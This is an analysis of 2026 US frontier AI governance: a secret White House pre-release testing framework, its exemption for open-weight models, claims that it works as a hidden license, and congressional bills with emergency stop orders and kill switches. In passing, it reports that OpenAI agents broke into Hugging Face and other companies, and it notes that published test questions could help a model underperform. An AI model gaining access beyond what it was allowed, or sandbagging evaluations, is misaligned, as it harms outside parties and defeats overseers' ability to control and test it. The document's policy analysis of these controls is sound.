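The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 to require a license, but the clause doesn't forbid them from requiring one under other legal authority, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers intact. Commerce could thus demand an export license from Anthropic on June 12 without violating the order's wording. Anthropic couldn't have enforced the clause in court anyway, because the order creates no rights against the government.

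### The framework finished in August

The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later the White House announced that the framework was ready, but it didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News also reported, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, that an official said the framework was finished.

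On August 4, officials went through the framework with staff from AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes open-weight models. The AI education firm SmarterX put the number of companies at about a dozen. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework.

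Outsiders therefore know about the contents almost entirely from unnamed people who were in the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account, and the right-hand column below is based on it.

| | In the published order | According to people briefed on the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
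| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review before release, preferably of a nearly finished model |
| Protection of the model | Safeguards for confidentiality, security and intellectual property | Storage in high-security environments, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
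| Open-weight models | No mention | Outside the framework, which also disclaims any restriction on open models after release |

The order's threshold and the framework's vague definition may be compatible. The classified benchmark could define "state-of-the-art", and officials would have had to leave it out of a briefing for company staff. But a developer that hasn't seen the benchmark would still have to guess what the term means.

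The Wall Street Journal's account, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), differs slightly in that it bases the definition on benchmarks of cybersecurity and hacking skills, which is closer to the order. Ramkumar's sources expected the review to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. They also warned that developers and the White House could disagree about which models qualify.

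The limits on employees' access would restrict a developer's own use of its new model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, calls internal use a blind spot in many earlier proposals and notes that an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the summer's break-ins at other companies. But if the reports are right, the limits would apply only during the review. Officials want to see models shortly before launch, so a company could use one internally for months before the limits began.

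### Which open models are exempt

News organizations described the exemption differently. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the guidelines exempt open models made by US companies such as Nvidia. Reuters, as cited by SmarterX, named Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama. Bloomberg focused on China. According to *“硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试”* (2026), an account of the Bloomberg report by the Chinese news site Guancha, officials told the companies on August 4 that open-weight models from Chinese competitors wouldn't need American safety tests either.

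*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report based on three people familiar with the policy, mentions no distinction by country. All these accounts are consistent if the framework covers only closed American models. It would then exclude all open-weight models, as well as closed models from China.

The exemption changes little for Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. A voluntary review works on companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government, and a laboratory in Beijing has much less reason to want that.

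The administration has considered other ways to limit the use of Chinese models. In 2025 it discussed an order that would have let US companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department weighed putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect have required a license for US access to their models. Officials also considered an advisory against using Chinese models. Each of these measures would act on American users or hosts, whom the US government can reach, instead of the developer.

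The exemption may also be temporary. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open-weight models initially outside the review might have to undergo it later if their capabilities jumped. Mitchell (2026) similarly reported in *SCOOP*, for the conservative Daily Signal, that officials at the August 4 meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models to the review.

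About a week later, a White House official went further in an interview with WIRED. Ifeng's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026) reports that the official expected the framework to cover open models within months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Kimi K3 had come fairly close to that level in July. A fixed threshold gets easier to reach as the technology improves, but if the threshold rises with the best closed models, open models might stay just below it indefinitely.

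The reported disclaimer would allow such a change. It concerns open models that are already released, so officials could still ask to test a new one before its developer uploads the weights.

### What an exemption from a voluntary review does

Unlike the EU AI Act, whose open-source exemption removes legal duties, the White House framework imposes none, so its exemption only removes the expectation that open-weight developers will take part in the review. They can skip it without worrying about displeasing the government, and they don't have to delay publication by up to 30 days.

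But the exemption could also put open-weight developers at a disadvantage, because customers may come to treat a completed review as a mark of approval and prefer closed models that have it. Some open-weight developers told Nolan they didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. WIRED's sources in the administration also worried that this double standard might discourage American companies from developing open models, but they recognized that a 30-day test could slow those companies down.

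If a hospital's lawyers know that federal experts have examined one model but not another, they may well choose the examined one, even though the framework doesn't publish a grade or promise that a reviewed model is safe. It's unclear how much business open-weight developers would lose as a result. Companies often choose open models for their price or because they can run them on their own machines, and a federal review doesn't change either advantage.

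### GPT-5.6 and the claim of a hidden license

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. It claims that the government now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when a company may release a model, and that these steps together amount to a license even though no single one does. The article's main evidence is the export order against Anthropic and the release of GPT-5.6.

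OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26. It showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and the government asked it to start with a smaller release. OpenAI agreed and gave the model to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, and OpenAI released it to the public that month.

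This was not a license by the strict definition. No law prohibited OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26, and the executive order has no penalty for a developer that declines to cooperate. Officials were still writing the framework at the time, so the episode can't show how the finished version works.

In practice, though, OpenAI kept the model in preview until the government cleared it, as a license applicant would. Altman's complaint is strong evidence that the company would not have chosen a slow launch on its own.

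OpenAI also had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing to cooperate. On June 26, two weeks after Commerce had imposed its license requirement, the public still couldn't use Anthropic's Fable 5. Executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if someone raised a safety concern after the release. He adds that OpenAI later delayed its latest class of tools while the administration completed the framework.

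This evidence supports the Center for American Progress on how OpenAI behaved, though it comes mostly from one company during one tense summer. There is no public case of the government refusing to clear a model under the framework. Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has released a covered model without a review, or what happened next, because the threshold is classified.

Critics come from both sides of American politics. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under Biden. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* used the milder phrase "shadow AI policy" for the combination of export controls, voluntary testing and purchasing guidelines.

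The administration says the framework is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out a license. In its June fact sheet, it contrasts working "hand-in-hand with American industry" with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach", and denies picking winners and losers. The official who spoke to WIRED said the framework remains voluntary largely because Trump believes formal regulation would only help China overtake the United States.

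These statements show what the administration intends and what the order authorizes. It is still unclear whether a company can safely refuse a request, because Commerce has shown that it will act against a model within days of its release. The review is most accurately described as a request backed by a possible stop order, and a few frontier developers have strong reasons to treat it as a license.

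The legal difference between a request and a license still matters to those developers. A company that ignores the request breaks no law until it receives a letter like Anthropic's, which it could then challenge in court. But a properly designed license would have published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, and the framework isn't known to offer any of these. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could exploit their absence to punish critics or favor a company in which his family has invested. In one of its hypothetical examples, the government secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee.

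The think tank supports some restrictions and accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Those protections would also apply to open-weight models.

The argument is so far mostly theoretical for open-weight developers, because the framework places no requirements on them and the export regulations exclude published weights. The government could still pressure a developer before it publishes its weights, but any hidden license that exists currently applies to closed models.

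### Who wanted open weights in or out

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government security reviews of both open and closed models. According to Guancha, Bloomberg described the exemption as a setback for him. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if a review slowed its open competitors. But Amodei's proposal would also apply to Anthropic, which had recently seen how an angry government can use power over model releases.

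Most of the industry disagreed. In a joint letter, 25 companies and organizations backed open-weight models and urged policymakers not to restrict or ban them prematurely. The signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Dell, IBM, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, but not Google, xAI or Anthropic. Many of the signatories have their own commercial interest in open models, since they publish them, host them or sell the computers that run them.

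National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office hosted the August 4 meeting, sided with the signatories. At a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas, he said the government wanted to support American open-source AI, which he considered enormously useful. He also argued for a flexible framework over regulation, saying a formal regime would stifle development and be out of date within 48 hours of being completed.

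The 48-hour figure is obviously rhetorical, but the concern about speed is reasonable, as the comparison with drug approval showed. This concern is a better argument against writing technical thresholds into law than against having a legal procedure. For example, a statute can require a decision within 30 days and let officials update the test as often as they like.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there is a large overlap between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. He thinks the administration exempted open models because it fears an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than it fears Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected the exemption to help Chinese open-source companies but doubted that this was the intention.

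Guancha reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent AI regulator that would give companies considerable influence over safety reviews. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers. The proposal was partly a response to complaints about the existing process. It was unclear whether an executive order or a law would create the regulator.

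### The campaign to publish the framework

The framework's secrecy has drawn more united opposition than its exemption for open weights. In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, because they know how the review works and their smaller competitors don't. The White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings.

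Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and officials' continuing revisions to the document. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". That seems right, because publishing the test questions could help a developer train a model to underperform on them, whereas publishing the deadlines, the reviewers' names and the treatment of open weights would reveal very little sensitive information.

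Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a Freedom of Information Act request for federal records. He contends that the framework is a final agency decision and that the agencies involved can't withhold it under executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential.

The exemption gives open-weight developers a particular reason to want to see the text. Some officials expect to add open models later, and a startup planning a release would want to know which capabilities would make its model subject to review. People outside the briefings also can't verify that the exemption exists in the form newspapers described.

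### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six leaders as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk.

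The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and hire an independent external auditor to check that they work. Each company would also form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against unintended access to computer systems, a kind of accident several developers had reported over the summer. The accord states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

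Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more guarded, telling reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion.

As reported, these promises concern how a company runs itself, whether its models are open or closed. Unlike the August framework, they therefore cover Meta and Nvidia as publishers of open weights. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't sign. An outside audit of a company's controls could be useful before it uploads a model, since the auditor might find that nobody had tested what happens when users remove the safeguards. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and nothing in the reported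 terms lets the government or the auditor stop a release.

Trump also promised a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force"; he had already told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its heads. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, lists four leaders and notes that the Force has no statutory authority. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

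The Force could advise the president to change the August framework, but it can't forbid a release itself. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework. The White House does not appear to have published it since, or to have extended the review to open-weight models.

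## Bills before Congress in 2026

The White House framework has no legal force, and the export order against Anthropic relied on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In 2026, members of Congress drafted several bills that would give the government explicit powers over frontier models. The two most detailed came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Both rely mainly on audits, and neither exempts open-weight models.

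### The June draft

Representative Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Representative Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her to back one. On June 4, two days after President Trump signed his executive order, they released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a House discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

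The draft covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They would have to publish a report on each new model no later than its release. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models. The verifier would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, two checks that California's SB 53 does not require.

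The draft would not let any official halt a dangerous model quickly. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to seven days to tell the attorney general, who could then ask a court to make the developer comply with the law. The draft's *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. The rules for frontier developers would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them.

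### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors took comments for seven weeks and then rewrote the draft's provisions on frontier models, according to a congressional statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. They introduced the bill on July 23 as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It keeps the compute threshold, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives as 10²⁶ operations. The sponsors' copy of the bill misprints this as "10✖26", or 260.

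The bill sorts developers above the threshold into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier have that tier's duties and those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
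| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

A developer must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $3 billion but earned only $45 million would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to write a safety framework. Still, the July bill covers more small developers than the June draft, which excluded developers with annual revenue of $50 million or less.

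A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This would close a gap in SB 53, under which a developer can limit its obligations by promising less in its framework. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a model trained with little enough compute could stay outside the law, however capable it was, unless Congress acted.

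Verifiers would judge very large developers against a standard that the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

If the verifier expected $50 billion in benefits, it could find the risk acceptable. Many people would disagree, especially those who faced the danger but gained little from the model. The standard also depends on forecasts of benefits and risks that nobody knows how to make reliably, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

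A verifier would report at least every six months and could recommend changes. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether it was adequate. The bill itself wouldn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, and a bad report wouldn't stop a release. But a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could stop the model.

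### How the emergency order would work

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use. An order could therefore apply to a model still in training, or to a finished model just before its developer releases the weights. The European Commission probably cannot impose such restrictions until a model is on the market.

The bill sets a demanding legal test. It requires a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which it defines much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for deaths and damage. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not have met the test on its own, but OpenAI would have had to report it because the bill counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident.

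The process would start with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too close. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary 30 days to hold it and decide:

10 + 30 = 40 days

The provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. Before it lapsed, the Secretary could replace it with a final order, which would require written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order repeatedly, but would need a new finding each time.

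Only the federal district court in Washington could review a final order, and it would have to treat the case as urgent. It could overturn the order if, for example, the Secretary's reasoning was arbitrary. Courts couldn't review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional.

The restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end before any court examined its merits. Anthropic would have been better off in other ways, because it would have received a statement of reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, and the Secretary would have had to justify the order at a hearing. Congress would have received a copy within three days.

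The lack of early court review is a bigger problem for an order against publishing weights, because courts might treat such an order as a restraint on speech. A developer could immediately challenge the emergency power as a whole, but might have to wait weeks to argue that the Secretary had misjudged its model.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like Commerce Secretary Lutnick's would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk. But an official could rely on export law again by citing a different danger, such as use by a foreign intelligence service.

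### The Kill Switch Act and the Senate draft

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or lesser limits in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Companies could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

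The cybersecurity agency CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. The effect on open-weight developers would depend largely on whether they had to be able to shut down copies they don't control. Congress or CISA could limit the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controls, as California's legislators did with SB 1047.

Congress would also need to reconcile the two July bills. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would override other federal powers over the same kind of risk unless they expressly refer to it. If Congress passed both bills without such a reference, Homeland Security might be able to act on a loss of control only when it posed no imminent catastrophe.

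Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating their own bill (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how far that power should go and who should run the safety tests. They had not published the text by September 14.

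The duty of care resembles SB 1047's requirement of "reasonable care". It lets the developer decide what precautions to take and someone else judge that decision later. A power to block a release applies before the harm, but it is only useful if officials have seen the model in time. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models, which could let officials see the models early enough.

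Another bill would create an AI Safety Board and require 45 days of access to a model before its release. Cruz blocked it in September. House members made further proposals in November.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, if the developer has over $50 million in annual revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations | The most powerful models, as CISA defines them | The most advanced models |
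| Before release | Publish a report by the time of release | Publish a report by the time of release | Have a working kill switch | Design the model to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Who can stop a model | No emergency power | Secretary of Commerce | Homeland Security | The government, to an extent under discussion |
| Court review | Courts decide enforcement cases | Final orders only, in Washington | Not reported | Federal court |
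| Open weights | No exemption | No exemption | Depends on how the shutdown duty is defined | No published text |
| State laws | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Overrides laws on three subjects, with no end date | Not reported | Overrides state AI laws |
| Status | Discussion draft, June | Referred to House committees, July | Introduced in the House, July | Under negotiation, September |

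### Audit, waiting period, stop order and license

If the law requires only audits, a developer can release a model on schedule whatever the auditor has found, and the auditor's last report may predate the model. An audit is therefore a better test of whether a company's procedures are sound than of whether a particular model is safe. Audits can still change what a company does, because the FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish the results, with sensitive details removed.

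Under a 45-day waiting period, a developer planning to release a model on June 1 would have to give it to the examiners by April 17. The developer could release the model on June 1 even if the examiners had never opened it. If the release required their consent, the 45 days would be a target for finishing a license review, and a slow review would delay the release.

The power to issue emergency stop orders doesn't change a model's release date unless an official uses it. A developer that receives an order is in a similar position to a company waiting for a license, because it can't proceed until the order lapses or someone lifts it. But under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to justify each renewal of the order, whereas a license applicant has to justify its own product.

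The FRONTIER Act uses the word "license" only for verifiers, and a model would not need one. Large developers would also have to file a statement of their owners and contacts and pay a fee before they could lawfully develop or release a frontier model, much as New York will require. The bill gives the Under Secretary no stated power to reject a complete filing on the ground that the model is dangerous. The senators' 2025 evaluation bill came closer to requiring a license because its text could be read to let officials delay a release while they tested the model.

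### What an order could do about downloaded weights

The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that requires a new public report. A company that had sold access to a closed model for a year would have to report again if it published the weights. This is sensible, since the earlier risk assessment may have relied on safeguards that users of the weights could remove. But the company could publish the report and the weights at the same time, so the Secretary wouldn't necessarily have time to act.

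The Secretary would be most likely to learn of a release planned by a very large developer, because a verifier would already have access to the company's records and staff. A smaller open-weight developer would have no such verifier. The bill would therefore give the government less warning about a startup's open-weight model, which couldn't be recalled after release, than about models from the companies most able to switch them off.

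Very little time would remain after the upload. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte of storage, the file is 2.8 terabytes. Over a connection that carries one billion bits per second, a copy takes:

2.8 trillion × 8 ÷ 1 billion = 22,400 seconds, or about six hours

A company with a faster connection could finish much sooner. If the Secretary acted the next morning, copies could already be in several countries.

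An emergency order could still make the developer close its own service, remove the official download and stop work on a stronger version. It would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. That might include a website that kept distributing the files on the developer's behalf. Large American hosting companies might withdraw the model even if the order didn't strictly bind them, because few would want to risk penalties of up to $10 million a day.

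An order under the bill covers a broad range of models but a narrower range of people. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it extends to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model. It also extends to later models trained largely on the model's outputs. It doesn't bind someone who downloaded the weights before the order and now modifies them alone, because that person isn't acting in concert with the developer. Courts use almost the same phrase to describe whom an injunction binds, and Judge Learned Hand explained in 1930 that a court can't "enjoin the world at large". The Secretary couldn't name the person modifying the weights in a new order either, because the power to issue orders applies only to a frontier developer's activities.

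If 10,000 people have copies of a model and 9,900 delete them when they hear of a shutdown order, accidents and casual misuse would fall greatly. The order would do almost nothing to stop a planned attack by one of the 100 who kept their copies, and an attacker is less likely to obey than a hospital or a software company. It would also deprive many people of a model they might have used to find and fix the weaknesses an attacker would exploit. An official considering a shutdown after the weights are in circulation would have to ask whether it would help defenders more than it hindered them.

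Congress could close some of the legal gap by forbidding anyone in the United States to possess or run a named model, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't do. Such a ban would require controls on private computers and wouldn't apply to copies abroad.

The bill also addresses the common argument that a model shouldn't be restricted if people can get the same help elsewhere. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer probably couldn't defend its model by pointing to a Chinese one with the same abilities. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule took nearly the opposite approach and relaxed its controls on closed models as larger open ones appeared. The new wording prevents each release from justifying the next, but it could also block an American model even when people could still download another that offers the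 same help.

### What would happen to state laws

The sponsors' most disputed choice was preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law. The June draft barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model of any size. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, this would displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and a California law requiring public summaries of training data. States could still regulate how people used AI.

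The draft also counted fine-tuning as development, so it might have preempted a state law that banned people from stripping the safeguards from downloaded weights, even though the original developer had released the model long before.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

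The FRONTIER Act narrows preemption of state law to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. California's law on training data would probably survive, because it isn't about catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for having no such protections of its own. Although the preemption clause is narrower than the June version, it has no end date, while the June version would have expired after three years.

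In some respects the federal duties are stricter than the state laws they would replace. They include yearly audits and minimum standards for safety frameworks, and a developer could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation. State attorneys general who opted in could sue to enforce the duties. For supporters of stronger rules, the main drawback is that states couldn't go further on these subjects if the technology changed and Congress didn't respond.

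The clause forbids "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that duties already in force aren't new. The sponsors plainly intend otherwise, since their summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. If they are right, preemption would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework, and until then there might be no American law requiring one.

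The clause may also override milder state laws while allowing harsher ones. A ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, like the one in SB 1047, is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement, so a state might still be able to pass one. A state licensing requirement would be harder to defend, because the clause covers catastrophic-risk rules that require outside approval before a model is released.

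The bill's effect on smaller open-weight models is similarly unclear. The preemption clause refers to any "AI model", but the bill defines catastrophic risk as involving a frontier model. A state could therefore argue that it could still regulate dangerous abilities in models below 10²⁶ operations. If courts disagreed, those models could be exempt from both the federal duties and any state rules on the three subjects.

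### Private regulators as a third route

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's proposed regulator would give the industry more responsibility than any of these bills would. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokers fund. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

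Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, although people sometimes describe it as an alternative to licensing. An AI body that closely copied FINRA would in effect license developers, though it would not necessarily approve each model. If membership were voluntary, the companies most in need of supervision could stay out. A Beijing laboratory that publishes weights would have little reason to join, whether membership was mandatory or voluntary.

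A private body with the power to halt a model would also face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI regulator modeled on FINRA might need a government official to confirm its most urgent orders, which would reduce its speed advantage.

Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise the model registry, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for private governance in the paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their design, the government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Companies must buy the services of one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government removes those that fail to achieve the required level of safety. Their main argument is that private firms can hire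 scarce experts and change their methods faster than an agency can.

The FRONTIER Act uses much of this design. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, favors it because Congress wouldn't have to write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the prospect of a competitive market of verifiers.

Verifiers in that market could depend on very few clients. If six companies qualified as very large developers and three verifiers served two each, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its business, which would give each client leverage over it. Credit-rating agencies faced similar pressure before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks whose securities they rated were also their customers. To counter this pressure, the bill would require that a verifier lose its license if models it verified turn out to lack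 adequate protection, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. But a verifier's leniency might come to light only after a catastrophe, and the bill would shield verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over one.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, proposed voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers certified by an approved private body would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. That protection would be especially valuable to open-weight developers, who can't supervise their users. For the same reason, a careful certifier would have to examine them more strictly before release.

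Private governance could supply expertise that the government lacks. A public authority that can stop a model is still needed, because a private verifier with only a handful of clients is poorly placed to shut down a client. The FRONTIER Act separates verification from the power to stop a model, which makes it a better starting point than a regulator that the companies have considerable influence over.

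### The midterms and the next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills that haven't become law by then expire. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes it in the remaining weeks, a member will have to reintroduce it under a new number. The same applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, the AI Safety Board bill and the 2025 evaluation bill. Members would also have to formally introduce the Great American AI Act and the senators' draft in the new Congress.

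Democrats will choose which bills the committees consider. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee. Before the August recess, he canceled a committee markup, the session at which members amend and vote on a bill. A Democratic chair could schedule one for the AI Safety Board bill. But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and President Trump, who has so far preferred voluntary agreements, can veto any bill that passes.

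The election also changes the bargaining over preemption. If Congress does nothing, California's SB 53 stays in force and New York's law takes effect on January 1. Democrats who prefer those laws to a weak federal one can wait. Republicans and companies that want a single national standard have more reason to offer concessions, such as a stronger power to stop dangerous models. Open-weight developers would then have to decide whether to seek an exemption, which neither of Obernolte and Trahan's texts gave them.

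## What exempting open-weight models does

Exempting a developer from a license removes more oversight than exempting it from a rule, because a developer that needs no license can publish a model that no official has seen. Lawmakers who write rules instead can lift some duties and keep others, as the EU does for open-source models.

Refusing any exemption can be drastic too. The dispute over SB 1047 showed that a duty to control copies after release can amount to a ban on publishing weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that checking who the users are, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where customers deploy a model also depend on the developer controlling access.

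| Requirement | With an exemption for open weights | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| License before release | Nobody has to review the model | The developer needs approval like everyone else |
| Testing and reporting before release | The developer can skip both | The developer can comply |
| Monitoring users or withdrawing the model | The developer can publish the weights | Open release is unlawful in practice |
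| Voluntary review | Officials don't expect the developer to take part | The developer may feel pressure to delay |

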